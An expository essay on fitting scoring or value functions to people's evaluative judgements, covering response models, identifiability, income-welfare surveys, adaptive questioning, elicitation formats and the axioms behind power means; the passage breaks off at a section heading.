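# Fitting Candidate Value Functions to Human Judgements

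## What it means to fit a value function to judgements

People can often say which of two outcomes is better without being able to state the rule behind their answer. Fitting a value function to judgements is a way to infer such a rule. Researchers collect the answers, write down formulas that could have produced them, and find the one that explains them best.

A respondent is asked to choose between two outcomes for two people. In the first, one person has a utility (a number for how well someone's life goes) of 3 and the other has 0, written (3,0). In the second, both have 1, written (1,1). Someone who adds the utilities picks (3,0), because its total is 3 rather than 2. Someone who looks only at the worst-off person picks (1,1), because that person has 1 rather than 0. So if the respondent picks (1,1), she isn't simply adding utilities, and the additive rule can be ruled out for her.

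Her answer is a *judgement*, meaning a reply to an evaluative question. Judgements can also be ratings or stated trade-offs. The sum and the minimum are both *scoring functions*, rules that give each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. "Value function" means the same thing here, but in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, it means the return a system can expect. The *hypothesis space* is the set of scoring functions under consideration, which in this example are the sum and the minimum. A realistic hypothesis space might include all the power means, a family of averages that runs from the ordinary average down to the minimum, and many other functions.

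Ruling out the sum after one answer assumed that the respondent always follows her rule. People misread questions and change their minds, so the analyst also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how scores turn into answers. If the respondent follows her rule nine times in ten, the answer (1,1) has a probability of 0.9 under the minimum and 0.1 under the sum. That answer therefore favours the minimum nine to one but does not rule out the sum.

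The *loss* measures how badly a candidate predicts the answers. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the candidate gave to the actual answer, which here is 0.11 for the minimum and 2.30 for the sum. If she faces ten such questions and picks the equal outcome in seven, the losses add up to 7.6 for the minimum and 16.4 for the sum. The minimum fits better, but it misses three answers, while a slip rate of one in ten predicts about one. She may slip more often than that, or her rule may be neither of the two. Either would be a case of *misspecification*, in which the true rule or response process lies outside what the analyst assumed.

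The general problem is then to choose the function f in the hypothesis space F that minimises

L(y₁, r(f, q₁)) + L(y₂, r(f, q₂)) + … + L(yₙ, r(f, qₙ)) + λ·C(f)

Here qᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ is the answer to it, and r(f, qᵢ) is the answer that f and the response model together predict, usually as a probability for each possible answer. L is the loss. C(f) measures how complicated f is, for instance by counting its adjustable numbers, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is there because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce any list of answers, including any mistakes in it.

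The analyst writes the questions, collects the judgements, chooses a hypothesis space, a response model, a loss and a penalty, and searches for the function that minimizes their total. The analyst then compares functions on *held-out data*, answers kept out of the fitting, and checks whether other functions fit as well. Finally, the analyst decides what the best function means, which the formula does not determine.

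That check matters because many functions fit a single answer. The product of the utilities also puts (1,1) first, by 1 to 0, and so does the sum of their square roots, by 2 to 1.73. More questions can separate these from the minimum. But no number of choices between outcomes can separate the minimum from twice the minimum, since the two rank every pair the same way. A function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, set out how identifiability depends on the data. Choices between outcomes that are certain fix a function only up to any transformation that preserves order. Choices between lotteries, if people maximise expected score, fix everything but its zero point and unit.

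Lotteries add information because they can distinguish value functions that rank outcomes in the same order. Suppose one function scores three outcomes 0, 4 and 9. An even chance of the worst or the best averages 4.5, which is better than getting the middle outcome for certain. A second function uses the square roots of those scores, which are 0, 2 and 3. The order is the same, but the gamble now averages 1.5, which is worse than the middle outcome's 2.

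### Three reasons to do it

One reason to fit a function is to predict answers. Any function that performs well on held-out data serves that purpose, even one that relies on a respondent's habit of choosing the first option on the page.

A psychologist who wants to describe the rule people use has to put the habit of choosing the first option in the response model, because that habit has nothing to do with how good the outcomes are. If two functions predict equally well on the questions asked so far, the psychologist also has to say which one people are using, or admit that they can't tell from the data.

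The remaining aim is to find a standard to adopt, a function that a public body or a machine could use to make decisions. A function that describes people's judgements perfectly can still be the wrong standard. Suppose someone's choices show that she gives strangers' utility half the weight of her neighbours'. A description of her values should include that weighting, but whether a standard should include it is a moral question that a better fit doesn't help settle. I suspect much of the confusion about this method comes from switching between these aims without noticing, since the same formula and software serve all of them.

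### How it differs from its neighbours

An alternative to fitting is to ask people for their principles, but their choices may not match what they say. Someone may sincerely say that only the total matters and then choose (1,1) over (3,0). In fitting, the choice is the evidence and the stated principle is one more candidate for the hypothesis space. This is an advantage if people apply rules they cannot articulate, but a drawback if the choice was a slip they would have corrected by applying their principle.

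In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers from an agent's actions the rewards that would make those actions sensible. The observer needs a model of what the agent knew and what else it could have done. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, give the example of a friend who goes to see a comedy. What her choice reveals about her taste depends on what else was playing. They contrast two ways of inferring preferences. One inverts a model of how preferences lead to decisions, and the other learns a direct mapping from features of the decision, such as how many other films she turned down, to the preference behind it.

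Each participant sorted a large number of observed decisions by how strongly each one indicated a preference, and the running-backwards account matched the sorting better. This is evidence about how people infer one another's preferences, but it doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct. Fitting to judgements uses the same structure, in which the analyst builds a forward model of answers and then inverts it. But an evaluative question presents the options to the respondent, so the analyst has less to guess about her knowledge and her alternatives than with observed decisions.

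A reward model in AI is usually a neural network that developers train on human comparisons until it gives higher scores to the outputs people prefer. It fits the general formula, with F as the set of functions the network can represent, but it doesn't provide a rule that anyone can read. A critic who reads a fitted rule such as "the minimum" can object to it or work out what it implies for cases nobody asked about. With a few billion network weights, the critic has to run the network and look at its scores to do either.

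### From income surveys to value learning

Economists were doing this long before anyone proposed it for machines. In 1968 van Praag argued that a person's welfare from income can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and that it follows a lognormal distribution function, W(y) = N((ln y − µ)/σ), where y is income and N is the cumulative normal curve. The resulting curve is S-shaped; µ fixes the income at which welfare reaches one half, and σ fixes how gradually welfare rises around it. He argued for this shape from theory. In *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept* (1988), van Praag acknowledged that the original lacked the kind of survey support he later offered.

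The surveys used what van Praag called the Income Evaluation Question, which gives respondents a list of labels from "very bad" to "very good" and asks what household income would match each label. He printed 25, 35, 45, 70, 120, 160 as a typical reply. To turn the labels into scores, he assumed as his response model that respondents space their answers evenly in welfare, so that six labels stand for 1/12, 3/12 and so on up to 11/12.

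The mean of the logarithms of the six amounts is 4.12, which estimates µ and puts this person's halfway income at about 61. Their standard deviation, 0.72, estimates σ. With these estimates, the lognormal function gives 23, 38, 53, 71, 100 and 166 for the six labels. These values are fairly close to the respondent's amounts, with the largest miss at "good", where the respondent wrote 120.

Across respondents, µ depended on current income. Van Praag estimates the effect at roughly 0.6, so someone with double the income needs about 50% more money to reach the same level of welfare. A model for predicting answers should clearly include this effect. It is much less clear whether a standard should include it, because an official using that standard would score the same income as worse for a person used to more. Van Praag found the effect puzzling, since traditional economic models assume that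 the value of a given income doesn't depend on who is judging it.

Van Praag and his colleague Arie Kapteyn based their evidence for the lognormal shape on answers from more than 12,000 people. The average correlation between the amounts and the lognormal pattern was 0.97 to 0.98. In 1978 Wierenga, in *The Individual Welfare Function of Income*, ran the same test on random numbers. He generated 1,000 artificial respondents by computer, drew up to eight incomes for each from the range between 15,000 and 50,000 guilders, and sorted them into rising order. The correlation was still about 0.97, although these incomes reflected no views about income.

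This is because nearly any rising list correlates strongly with any other. Wierenga concluded that the survey results gave the lognormal no substantial support, though they didn't count against it either. He also doubted the response model, since it implies that people would name the same incomes if the questionnaire used a different set of labels. He wanted more information from each person: whether the fitted function predicts their judgements of incomes they hadn't yet considered, how they compare differences between incomes, and whether they give the same answers on another day. Van Praag, Kapteyn and Floor van Herwaarden replied in the same issue of the journal.

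A high correlation is weak evidence for a function on its own, but the same answers can still favour one function over another. In *Empirical comparison of the shape of welfare functions*, van Herwaarden and Kapteyn (1981) compared the lognormal with 12 alternatives, using eight samples, 11 wordings of the survey questions and about 14,000 respondents. The lognormal left less variance unexplained than every alternative except the plain logarithm, which did slightly better. They nonetheless suggested keeping the lognormal for theoretical and practical reasons, and called for more work on the measurement procedure.

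Van Praag's own data also fit a logarithm somewhat better than the lognormal. For a sample of about 500 Americans, he reported the average position of each label on a standardised scale of log income: −1.29, −0.78, −0.26, 0.26, 0.76 and 1.31. The gaps are all between 0.50 and 0.55. If the labels are evenly spaced in welfare, as he assumed, a logarithm implies equal gaps, while the lognormal implies gaps of about 0.7 at the two ends and 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle. He nevertheless read the averages as a striking match to the lognormal. This is understandable, because the two curves are hard to tell apart over the ordinary range of incomes. Plotted against log income, a logarithm is exactly straight and the middle of the lognormal curve is nearly so.

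Tinbergen (1991), in *On the measurement of welfare*, favoured the logarithm. He wrote that it fit best of all the functions tested, and it makes each extra unit of income worth less than the one before. He attributed the Dutch group's preference for the lognormal to convenience in applications. The logarithm has no upper limit, and Tinbergen thought it debatable whether welfare needs one. Van Praag wanted a bounded scale because every rating people use has a top and a bottom, but he granted that other increasing functions could serve the same purpose and that the choice rests partly on convention.

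The lognormal and logarithmic functions can rank the same income splits in opposite orders. If two people both have the welfare function of the respondent above and we add their welfare together, then under the lognormal, incomes of 10 and 30 give a total of 0.167, while incomes of 20 and 20 give 0.121. The unequal split therefore ranks higher under the lognormal, but lower under the logarithm. This happens because, at low incomes, the S-shaped lognormal curve gets steeper as income rises. The respondent named no income below 25, so her answers provide little evidence about the range where the choice of function matters most.

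In AI the idea came in as a response to a different worry, namely that a machine built to maximise a specific reward may end up far from what people value. The entry on value learning at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011), and notes that Nick Bostrom treats the subject at length in his book *Superintelligence*. Dewey would give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's interactions so far. The agent then acts on the average over the pool, so it never has to declare a winner. (Ambitious value learning goes further, and looks for a function good enough to define what a very capable AI should pursue.)

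Averaging brings back the problem of scale. If the agent gives the minimum a probability of 0.9 and the sum 0.1, then (1,1) scores 1.1 on average and (3,0) scores 0.3, so the agent picks (1,1). Multiplying the sum by 100 changes none of the choices it implies, so the agent can't learn the right scale from choices between outcomes. But the averages become 20.9 and 30, and the agent picks (3,0) instead.

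"Inverse value learning" is not a settled name for any of this. *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an unrelated technique in which a separate network adjusts a language model's raw output scores.

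## Asking questions that tell candidates apart

A question helps choose between two scoring functions only if they imply different answers to it. The choice between (3,0) and (1,1), for instance, can't separate the minimum from the product, because both score (1,1) higher. An analyst can check this before talking to anyone by working out the answer each function implies.

The same check works for a whole family of candidates, such as the power means. For n people the power mean is ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p)/n)^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives more weight to the worse off, through the geometric mean at p = 0 and on towards the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. (Economists usually write the same ranking as an isoelastic function, the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α), where α = 1 − p measures aversion to inequality.)

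When p = 0.5, the outcome (9,1) ties with (4,4), because the square roots of 9 and 1 average 2, and 2 squared is 4. A respondent prefers (9,1) if her p is higher than 0.5 and (4,4) if it is lower, so her answer shows only which side of 0.5 her p is on. If she picks (4,4), the next question can be (9,1) against (3.48, 3.48), which tie at about p = 0.25. If she then picks (9,1), her p is between 0.25 and 0.5, and if she picks the equal outcome again, it is below 0.25.

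All this assumes that she uses a power mean. She might instead use a *rank-weighted function*, which adds up utilities with weights that depend on each person's position from worst off to best off. If she gives a weight of 0.625 to the worse-off person and 0.375 to the other, (9,1) scores 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 9 = 4, which also ties with (4,4). Multiplying every number by ten doesn't separate the two functions, since (90,10) scores 40 under both. Adding ten to every number does, because (19,11) has a rank-weighted score of 14, still level with (14,14), but a power mean of 14.73. With a gap of eight, the rank-weighted score is always 1 below the average, while the power mean is 1 below it for (9,1) but only 0.27 below it for (19,11).

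A predicted tie makes a poor test because someone who is indifferent could pick either outcome. Raising the equal outcome to (14.4, 14.4) removes the tie. The rank-weighted function then ranks the equal outcome higher, while the power mean ranks (19,11) higher. Questions like this are useful because the candidates predict different answers. An analyst who asks only about (9,1) and various equal outcomes can estimate p to two decimal places even for someone whose judgements don't follow a power mean.

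### Choosing the next question from the last answer

In *adaptive question selection*, the analyst uses each answer to decide what to ask next. The starting point is a list of candidates with a probability for each. Suppose there are four, all equally likely: the power means with p = 1, 0.5 and 0, and the rank-weighted function above. Suppose also that the respondent follows her rule nine times in ten, whatever the question. These are the outcomes that each candidate favours in four possible questions:

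| Question | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | Rank-weighted | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9,1) or (2,2) | unequal | unequal | unequal | unequal | 0 bits |
| (9,1) or (3.5, 3.5) | unequal | unequal | equal | unequal | 0.41 bits |
| (9,1) or (4.5, 4.5) | unequal | equal | equal | equal | 0.41 bits |
| (19,11) or (14.6, 14.6) | unequal | unequal | equal | equal | 0.53 bits |

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A question's expected information is the uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew her rule. Slips account for that remaining uncertainty, which is 0.47 bits here. All four candidates favour (9,1) over (2,2), so a surprising answer could only be a slip, and the question gives no information about her rule. The candidates split two against two on the question about (19,11), so her answer is as unpredictable as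 a coin toss and the expected information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The analyst asks the respondent to choose between (19,11) and (14.6, 14.6), and she picks (14.6, 14.6). Bayes' rule raises the probabilities of the geometric mean and the rank-weighted function to 0.45 each and lowers those of the other two candidates to 0.05 each. Asking about (9,1) against (3.5, 3.5) would now give 0.53 bits of expected information, and (9,1) against (4.5, 4.5) only 0.12, although the two questions were equally informative at the start. So the analyst asks about (3.5, 3.5). If the respondent picks (9,1), the probability of the rank-weighted function rises to 0.75 and the other three are at 0.08 each. The analyst continues until one candidate is probable enough or the respondent wants to stop.

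This method's weakness is that it only selects questions on which the listed candidates disagree. If the list contained only power means, the analyst could spend the whole interview varying the equal alternative to (9,1), and a respondent with the rank-weighted function would look like someone with a p of about 0.5. It makes sense to reserve a few questions for the analyst to choose on other grounds.

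*Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* proposes a way, not yet tested, to train a language model to interview people adaptively. Developers would first train the model on many people's questionnaire answers, each tagged with an identifier for the person. They would then go back through each person's answers and repeatedly pick the question whose answer most raises the model's probability for the right identifier. Finally, they would train the model on these efficient interviews. The search can look at an answer before choosing its question, which a live interviewer can't do. But identifying the person is the wrong target for fitting a value function, because an unusual hobby might identify someone at once and reveal nothing about how she weighs one person's welfare against another's.

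### What each format reveals and costs

A pairwise choice is easy to make, but it gives at most one bit of information, and less if respondents sometimes choose by mistake. Some respondents also favour whichever option comes first, so the analyst should vary the order.

A stated trade-off gives more information in a single answer. If a respondent says that (4,4) would be exactly as good as (9,1), then p is 0.5. But few people can give such a number with confidence, and small differences matter. If she had said (3.5,3.5) instead, p would be about 0.26.

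Dolan and Tsuchiya (2010), in *Determining the parameters in a social welfare function using stated preference data*, used a series of choices to find the point at which people were indifferent between two health programmes. Interviewers told members of the British public that people in the highest social class live five years longer on average than those in the lowest, then described the programmes. Programme A benefited both classes equally, while programme B gave the same total benefit to the worse-off class alone. If someone chose B, the interviewer reduced B's benefit in steps until the person switched to A. Dolan and Tsuchiya took the point of indifference to be midway between the benefit at which the person last chose B and the benefit at which they first chose A.

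A falling series is easier to follow than scattered choices, but the list of steps can suggest an answer. Dolan and Tsuchiya changed the steps in a second round of interviews, partly to see whether people were picking the middle of the list. A series also gives only a limit for people who never switch. Dolan and Tsuchiya counted everyone who chose A at the start as neutral about inequality, though they accepted that some may have wanted more inequality. Other respondents saw the same five-year gap, but between women and men. The trade-offs depended on which groups were unequal, and a function of the life expectancies alone can't represent that.

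Respondents can also divide a budget. Suppose someone has 12 doses of a medicine for two patients, one of whom gains 2 units of health from each dose and the other 1. Maximizing the sum of their health means giving all 12 doses to the patient who gains more. At p = 0.5 the best split is 8 doses for that patient and 4 for the other, at p = 0 it is 6 and 6, and under the minimum it is 4 and 8. One answer can therefore locate p quite closely in the upper part of the range. Lower values of p are harder to tell apart, because the best split at p = −1 is already about 5 and 7, one dose away from the split under the minimum. The rank-weighted function with a weight of 0.625 gives the same best split as the sum, 12 and 0, so this question can't separate those two.

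In *Aversion to Health Inequality, Correlation and Causation*, O'Donnell, Robson and Van Ourti (2021) ran a pilot in which 32 students each made 31 divisions among three recipients. They estimated the rule from many rounds together, so a student could make mistakes as long as her answers followed the rule on average. The drawbacks are a long session and a harder task, since the student has to work out what each division would do before she can judge it.

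Ratings are quicker, and they carry information about the size of differences. If someone rates three outcomes 20, 50 and 60, the first step looks three times as large as the second. But this holds only if she uses the scale evenly, an assumption like the one Wierenga doubted in van Praag's income surveys. People can also easily give ratings without understanding the question, which can bias the result in one direction. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, found that people who struggled with the questions tended to rate every improvement alike, which looks the same as having no aversion to inequality.

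### Gambles over life satisfaction

Gambles also show how large the differences between outcomes are, if respondents can think clearly about probabilities. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used them with 300 UK adults. The participants read descriptions of five lives, whose median ratings for life satisfaction were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. They then chose between having one life for certain and taking a gamble that would give them either a better life or a worse one. The gamble started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life. Each time they refused, the chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million.

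In another set of gambles, participants took the role of policymakers and chose between giving everyone the same life and adopting a policy that would help some people and harm others. The policy would also affect the participants, who didn't know whether it would help or harm them.

If someone is indifferent when the chance of the worse life is q, expected utility theory implies that the loss weighs (1 − q)/q times as much as the gain. Cooper and colleagues call this ratio λ, with 1 being neutral. With gambles that risk death excluded, the median participant had a λ of 2.2 for personal risk and 4.0 for inequality in society. The two figures would be the same if people judged a society purely as a gamble on their own place in it. Aversion to inequality had no detectable link to political views.

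These numbers depend heavily on the steps in the series. Cooper and colleagues placed the point of indifference midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the last refusal and the first acceptance. So a person who refuses 1 in 2 and accepts 1 in 5 gets a λ of 2.2 for that gamble, though the true value could be anywhere from 1 to 4. A person who accepts the first offer gets 0.4, so nobody who gives a plain yes or no to the first offer can be scored as neutral. The median was 2.2 in each of the four main personal gambles, which means only that the typical participant refused once and then accepted.

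λ is also different from α. Faced with a certain 4 or a gamble on 2 or 6, someone with a λ of 4 has an α of about 2.5. With a certain 8 or a gamble on 6 or 10, the same λ requires an α of about 5.3, because the gaps are smaller in proportion to the levels.

People tend to overweight small probabilities, which can look like caution. To test for this, Cooper and colleagues calculated the uniform level of life satisfaction that would be as good as the actual UK distribution, whose mean is 7.45. It was 0.46 to 1.76 points below the mean, depending on the method. They then applied a published correction, under which a typical person treats a chance of 1 in a million as if it were 2 in 1,000, and the gap shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. Some aversion to risk remained, but much of its size depended on the assumption about probabilities. They also had to extrapolate the correction to chances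 below 1 in 100, because they found no measurements in that range.

The survey took 23 minutes on average, and about one participant in six couldn't complete every gamble. Some said they lacked context or were uncomfortable with choices about death.

### How the format changes the estimate

For income, questions about transferring money from richer to poorer people usually give an α of 0.1 to 0.5, while comparisons of whole societies give 1 to over 3, as Layard and Oparina report. This is a big difference. If one person has a quarter of another's income, an extra pound for the poorer person counts twice as much at α = 0.5 and 64 times as much at α = 3. (Neither figure measures aversion to inequality in utility. Someone who simply adds utilities, but believes that utility rises with the logarithm of income, has an α of 1 over income.)

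Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, found the gap within the same people, so it wasn't caused by comparing different samples. They mailed a questionnaire to 3,000 randomly chosen Finns, and 45% replied. One question proposed taxing high earners an extra 100 euros and passing on to people with low incomes whatever was left after losses. The other offered a choice between two wage distributions. Pirttilä and Uusitalo set the numbers in both questions so that someone with a particular α would be indifferent, and randomly gave each respondent a version for an α of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3.

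In the version for α = 1, 25 of the 100 euros reached the poor. Its wage question compared two sets of monthly wages for a low, a middle and a high earner: 1,570, 2,340 and 3,480 euros in one, and 1,280, 2,580 and 5,190 euros in the other.

Even when 50 euros reached the recipient, 36% of respondents opposed the transfer and 30% supported it, which suggests a median α below 0.5. Yet 58% preferred the more equal wages in the α = 3 version of the wage question, which suggests a median above 3. Since 0.5 and 3 were the lowest and highest values tested, the true gap could be wider. Of the 505 people who opposed the transfer, 320 preferred the more equal wages.

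Pirttilä and Uusitalo offer several explanations. People may want fair pay but object to unconditional payments to those who don't work. The transfer question states the loss, whereas respondents have to work it out in the wage question. People may also dislike inequality among low incomes but not among high ones, which no single α can express.

Many respondents may also have ignored the amounts. Between the mildest and the most extreme version of the transfer question, the money reaching the poor fell from 50 euros to 1.50, but support fell only from 30% to 24%. Taken literally, the answers imply that nearly a quarter of respondents had an α above 3. It seems more likely that they were voting for redistribution in principle. The wage question has a similar weakness, because the analyst's α depends on a full wage distribution but the respondent sees only three wages. Someone who treated those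 wages as three groups of equal size would need an α of about 5 to be indifferent in the version for α = 3.

People's choices between societies may also reflect their attitudes to risk. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, asked people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. They found a median between 2 and 3, which they describe as risk aversion, though others often read it as aversion to inequality. They also found that most people would give something up to live in a more equal society. A single α would combine these two separate preferences.

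The format seems to matter for life satisfaction too. With a λ of 4, each two-point step is worth a quarter of the step below it, so moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth 1/64 as much as moving them from 2 to 4. In Layard and Oparina's ratings, it is worth more than half as much. An analyst who uses only one format can't tell how much of an estimate comes from the format and how much from people's values. It is safer to ask the same people questions in at least two formats and look for one scoring function that predicts all their answers, with a suitable response model for each format.

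### Checking answers before fitting

Some checks require no candidate function. The simplest is to ask the same question twice, with other questions in between. If a respondent follows her rule nine times in ten and slips at random, her two answers agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). We can therefore use the rate of agreement to estimate the slip rate for the response model. This estimate excludes mistakes she makes consistently, such as misreading the scale. The method also works only when the repeats are close together, because she may change her mind over months.

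Asking more questions than there are unknowns also lets researchers check how well a model fits. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the four unknown utilities in their personal series from four gambles, but the model would then fit the answers exactly, leaving no errors to measure. They added four more gambles, and the model then passed a common threshold for a good fit for 53% of participants. They had no extra gambles about society, so they couldn't check the higher aversion there in the same way.

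Checks can also exclude answers that reflect real values. About 5% of participants rated a clearly better life below a worse one. In the pilot, some people explained such ratings by saying that a person needs challenges rather than a perfect life. Cooper and colleagues discarded these answers as misunderstandings of life satisfaction. That is reasonable for measuring satisfaction, but an analyst studying what people think makes a life good would want to keep them.

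*The Priced Survey Methodology* (Seror, 2023) describes a way to test whether any function in a broad class could explain a person's answers. Respondents fill in the same survey several times, answering freely in the first round. In later rounds, each answer starts at one end of its scale, and respondents spend credits from a limited budget to move it. The prices vary between rounds, and the budget is always too small to reach all their first-round answers, so they have to decide which items matter more to them.

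Suppose a respondent rates her agreement with two statements from 0 to 10 and freely answers 6 and 6. In a later round, both ratings start at 0 and she has 10 credits to spend on raising them. A point costs 2 credits on the first statement and 1 on the second, and she chooses 4 and 2. In another round the prices are swapped, and she chooses 2 and 4. Each time she spent all 10 credits, although her answer from the other round would have cost only 8, leaving 2 to get closer to 6 and 6. So her first choice implies that she prefers 4 and 2 to 2 and 4, and her second implies the reverse. No function that rises towards her free answer can explain both choices.

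Her answers violate the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, which rules out such contradictions, including longer cycles across several rounds. Seror proves that a person's answers satisfy the axiom exactly when some continuous, concave function with a single peak could explain them. The axiom provides no way to choose among such functions.

A common score for near misses is the largest share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. In the example it is 80%, because with 8 credits the other answer would have left nothing over. Seror tried the method on 100 people, with two questions and nine rounds, and the average score was 92%. Random answers might also score high, just as random incomes gave Wierenga a correlation of 0.97. They will produce few contradictions if the sets of affordable answers rarely overlap. An analyst can check by scoring random answers to the same nine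 rounds.

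## Choosing which functions to consider

A scoring function can depend only on what the analyst records about each outcome. If the analyst records only people's happiness, two outcomes with equal happiness must get equal scores, even if people can choose their work in only one of them. Collecting more human judgements won't correct this, because none of the candidate functions depends on freedom.

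The omission can also go unnoticed. Suppose a respondent judges outcomes by adding up their happiness and freedom, and in every question so far the happier outcome has also been freer by the same amount. A function of happiness alone then predicts all her answers. But it would wrongly predict that she favours a change that raises happiness by 1 and lowers freedom by 2.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, tried to measure what happiness leaves out. They treated a person's utility as a function of many "aspects" of well-being. The list has to include everything people care about, and the aspects should not overlap, because a concern listed under two names would be counted twice.

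Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013) collected 136 aspects from existing surveys, from works of philosophy, psychology and economics, and from their own discussions. In the *Web Appendix to "Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction"*, they describe how they checked for overlap. They counted two aspects, A and B, as distinct if they could think of something a person might want that was an example of A but not B, and something else that was an example of B but not A. They broke religion down into things that non-religious people may also value, such as having people around who share your beliefs. They left out freedom from death because nobody can have it.

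About 4,600 Americans then chose between paired options that differed on two to six aspects over the next four years. One option might rate "much higher" on health and the other "much higher" on life satisfaction, with everything else equal. A computer picked the aspects and ratings at random, so happiness and freedom didn't always rise together. Respondents said how strongly they preferred one option, and Benjamin and colleagues used linear regression to estimate each aspect's weight.

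Of 108 aspects of a person's own life, the overall well-being of the respondent and their family had the largest weight, followed by the family's happiness and the respondent's health. Life satisfaction ranked 11th and "how happy you feel" 39th. When respondents voted on national policies that would affect everyone, freedom of choice ranked first. A function of happiness alone would therefore leave out many things that influenced these answers.

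The ranking is less useful as a list of components for a value function, because some items overlap. "Overall well-being", for example, includes health and happiness. Benjamin and colleagues deliberately included such broad items to test whether one question could stand in for many. Social status and power over others had weights near or below zero, although other research suggests that people care a lot about status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. If so, the weights would be flawed as a description of people's values, but they might still be suitable as a standard.

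A long list of inputs also forces the analyst to simplify how the inputs combine. With 136 aspects, there are 9,180 pairs in which one aspect could affect the other's importance. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that the effects of small changes simply add up, so that they could estimate one weight per aspect.

In judgements about income, the missing input is often the reason one person has more. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews many surveys in which people distinguish income due to effort from income due to luck. A function of incomes alone has to give (9,1) the same score whether the difference is due to effort or luck.

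The inputs should also describe the situation as the respondent sees it. Schokkaert and Tarroux discuss work by Kuhn (2013), who found that East Germans wanted a larger reduction in wage inequality than West Germans did, but also believed that wages were more unequal to begin with. The two groups wanted about the same level of inequality in the end, so the larger reduction does not show that East Germans were more averse to inequality.

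### From axioms to formulas

Once the analyst has chosen the inputs, there are still infinitely many ways to combine them. The analyst can narrow these down with *axioms*, general conditions on how a function ranks outcomes. For example, if the inputs are people's utilities and all of them are positive, a few axioms can reduce the space to a family with one adjustable number.

*Monotonicity* means that an outcome gets better if someone's utility rises and nobody's falls. It rules out preferring (4,4) to (9,4) for the sake of equality.

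*Symmetry* means that it doesn't matter which person has which utility. It rules out giving neighbours more weight than strangers.

*Separability* means that people who have the same utility in both outcomes make no difference to which outcome is better. It rules out functions that depend on people's relative positions. For example, suppose a function multiplies the lowest of three utilities by 5, the middle one by 3 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. Two people can have utilities of either (2, 8) or (4, 4), and a third person has the same utility either way. If the third person has 0, the outcomes score 14 and 16, so the equal split is better. If the third person has 10, they score 44 and 42, so the unequal split is better.

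*Scale invariance* means that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. It rules out functions with a fixed threshold, such as one that gives priority only to people whose utility is below 5.

These four axioms lead to the power means, provided that there are at least three people and that tiny changes in utility never make the ranking jump. The first step is to show that the score must be a sum, φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ), where φ converts each person's utility into a contribution to the total. Suppose that raising Ann from 8 to 10 exactly offsets lowering Ben from 5 to 4, and also exactly offsets lowering him from 4 to 3.2. By separability, Ann's gain is worth the same in both comparisons, so Ben's two losses must be equally bad. Repeating such comparisons builds up φ for Ben. Symmetry makes φ the same for everyone, and monotonicity makes it increase.

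Scale invariance then determines the shape of φ. If multiplying all utilities by the same number leaves every trade-off unchanged, an extra unit of utility must lose the same proportion of its value each time a person's utility doubles, whether from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 8. Only a power of u behaves this way, so an extra unit is worth u^(p−1), up to a constant factor. At p = 0, its value halves with each doubling. Adding up these values from low to high utility gives φ(u) = u^p/p, or the logarithm of u when p = 0. Summing φ(u) across people ranks outcomes exactly as the power mean does.

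*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives axioms like these as the reason for searching only among power means. It also allows weighted versions, which drop symmetry so that some people can count for more than others.

None of the four axioms requires concern for the worse off. With p = 2, for example, (9,1) scores 6.4, while (6,6) scores only 6. To exclude this, economists add the *Pigou-Dalton principle of transfers*, under which an outcome improves if a better-off person gives some amount to a worse-off person and the two don't change places. This restricts p to values below 1. The minimum is only a limit of the family, and it violates monotonicity because it gives (3,1) and (1,1) the same score.

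Rank-weighted functions come from a different set of axioms. One is *translation invariance*, which means that adding the same amount to everyone's utility doesn't change how outcomes are ranked. It rules out the view that a gap of eight matters less between 19 and 11 than between 9 and 1. If we keep separability and replace scale invariance with translation invariance, we still don't get rank weights. Instead, the value of an extra unit must fall by the same proportion with each unit added, which makes φ an exponential curve, or a straight line if that proportion is zero.

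To get rank weights, we also have to weaken separability. Under *rank-dependence*, unaffected people are irrelevant only in comparisons where everyone keeps the same place in the order from worst off to best off. The score is still a sum, but each place can have its own φ. If we require both scale invariance and translation invariance, the value of an extra unit has to be both a power function and an exponential function of u, which is possible only if it is constant. Each place therefore has a fixed weight, and the score is the weighted sum of utilities. The principle of transfers holds if the weights fall from the worst off to the best off.

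With full separability and both kinds of invariance, all weights have to be equal, which leaves only the plain sum. So anyone averse to inequality has to give up one of these three axioms. Power means violate translation invariance, and rank-weighted functions violate full separability.

### Testing the axioms on people

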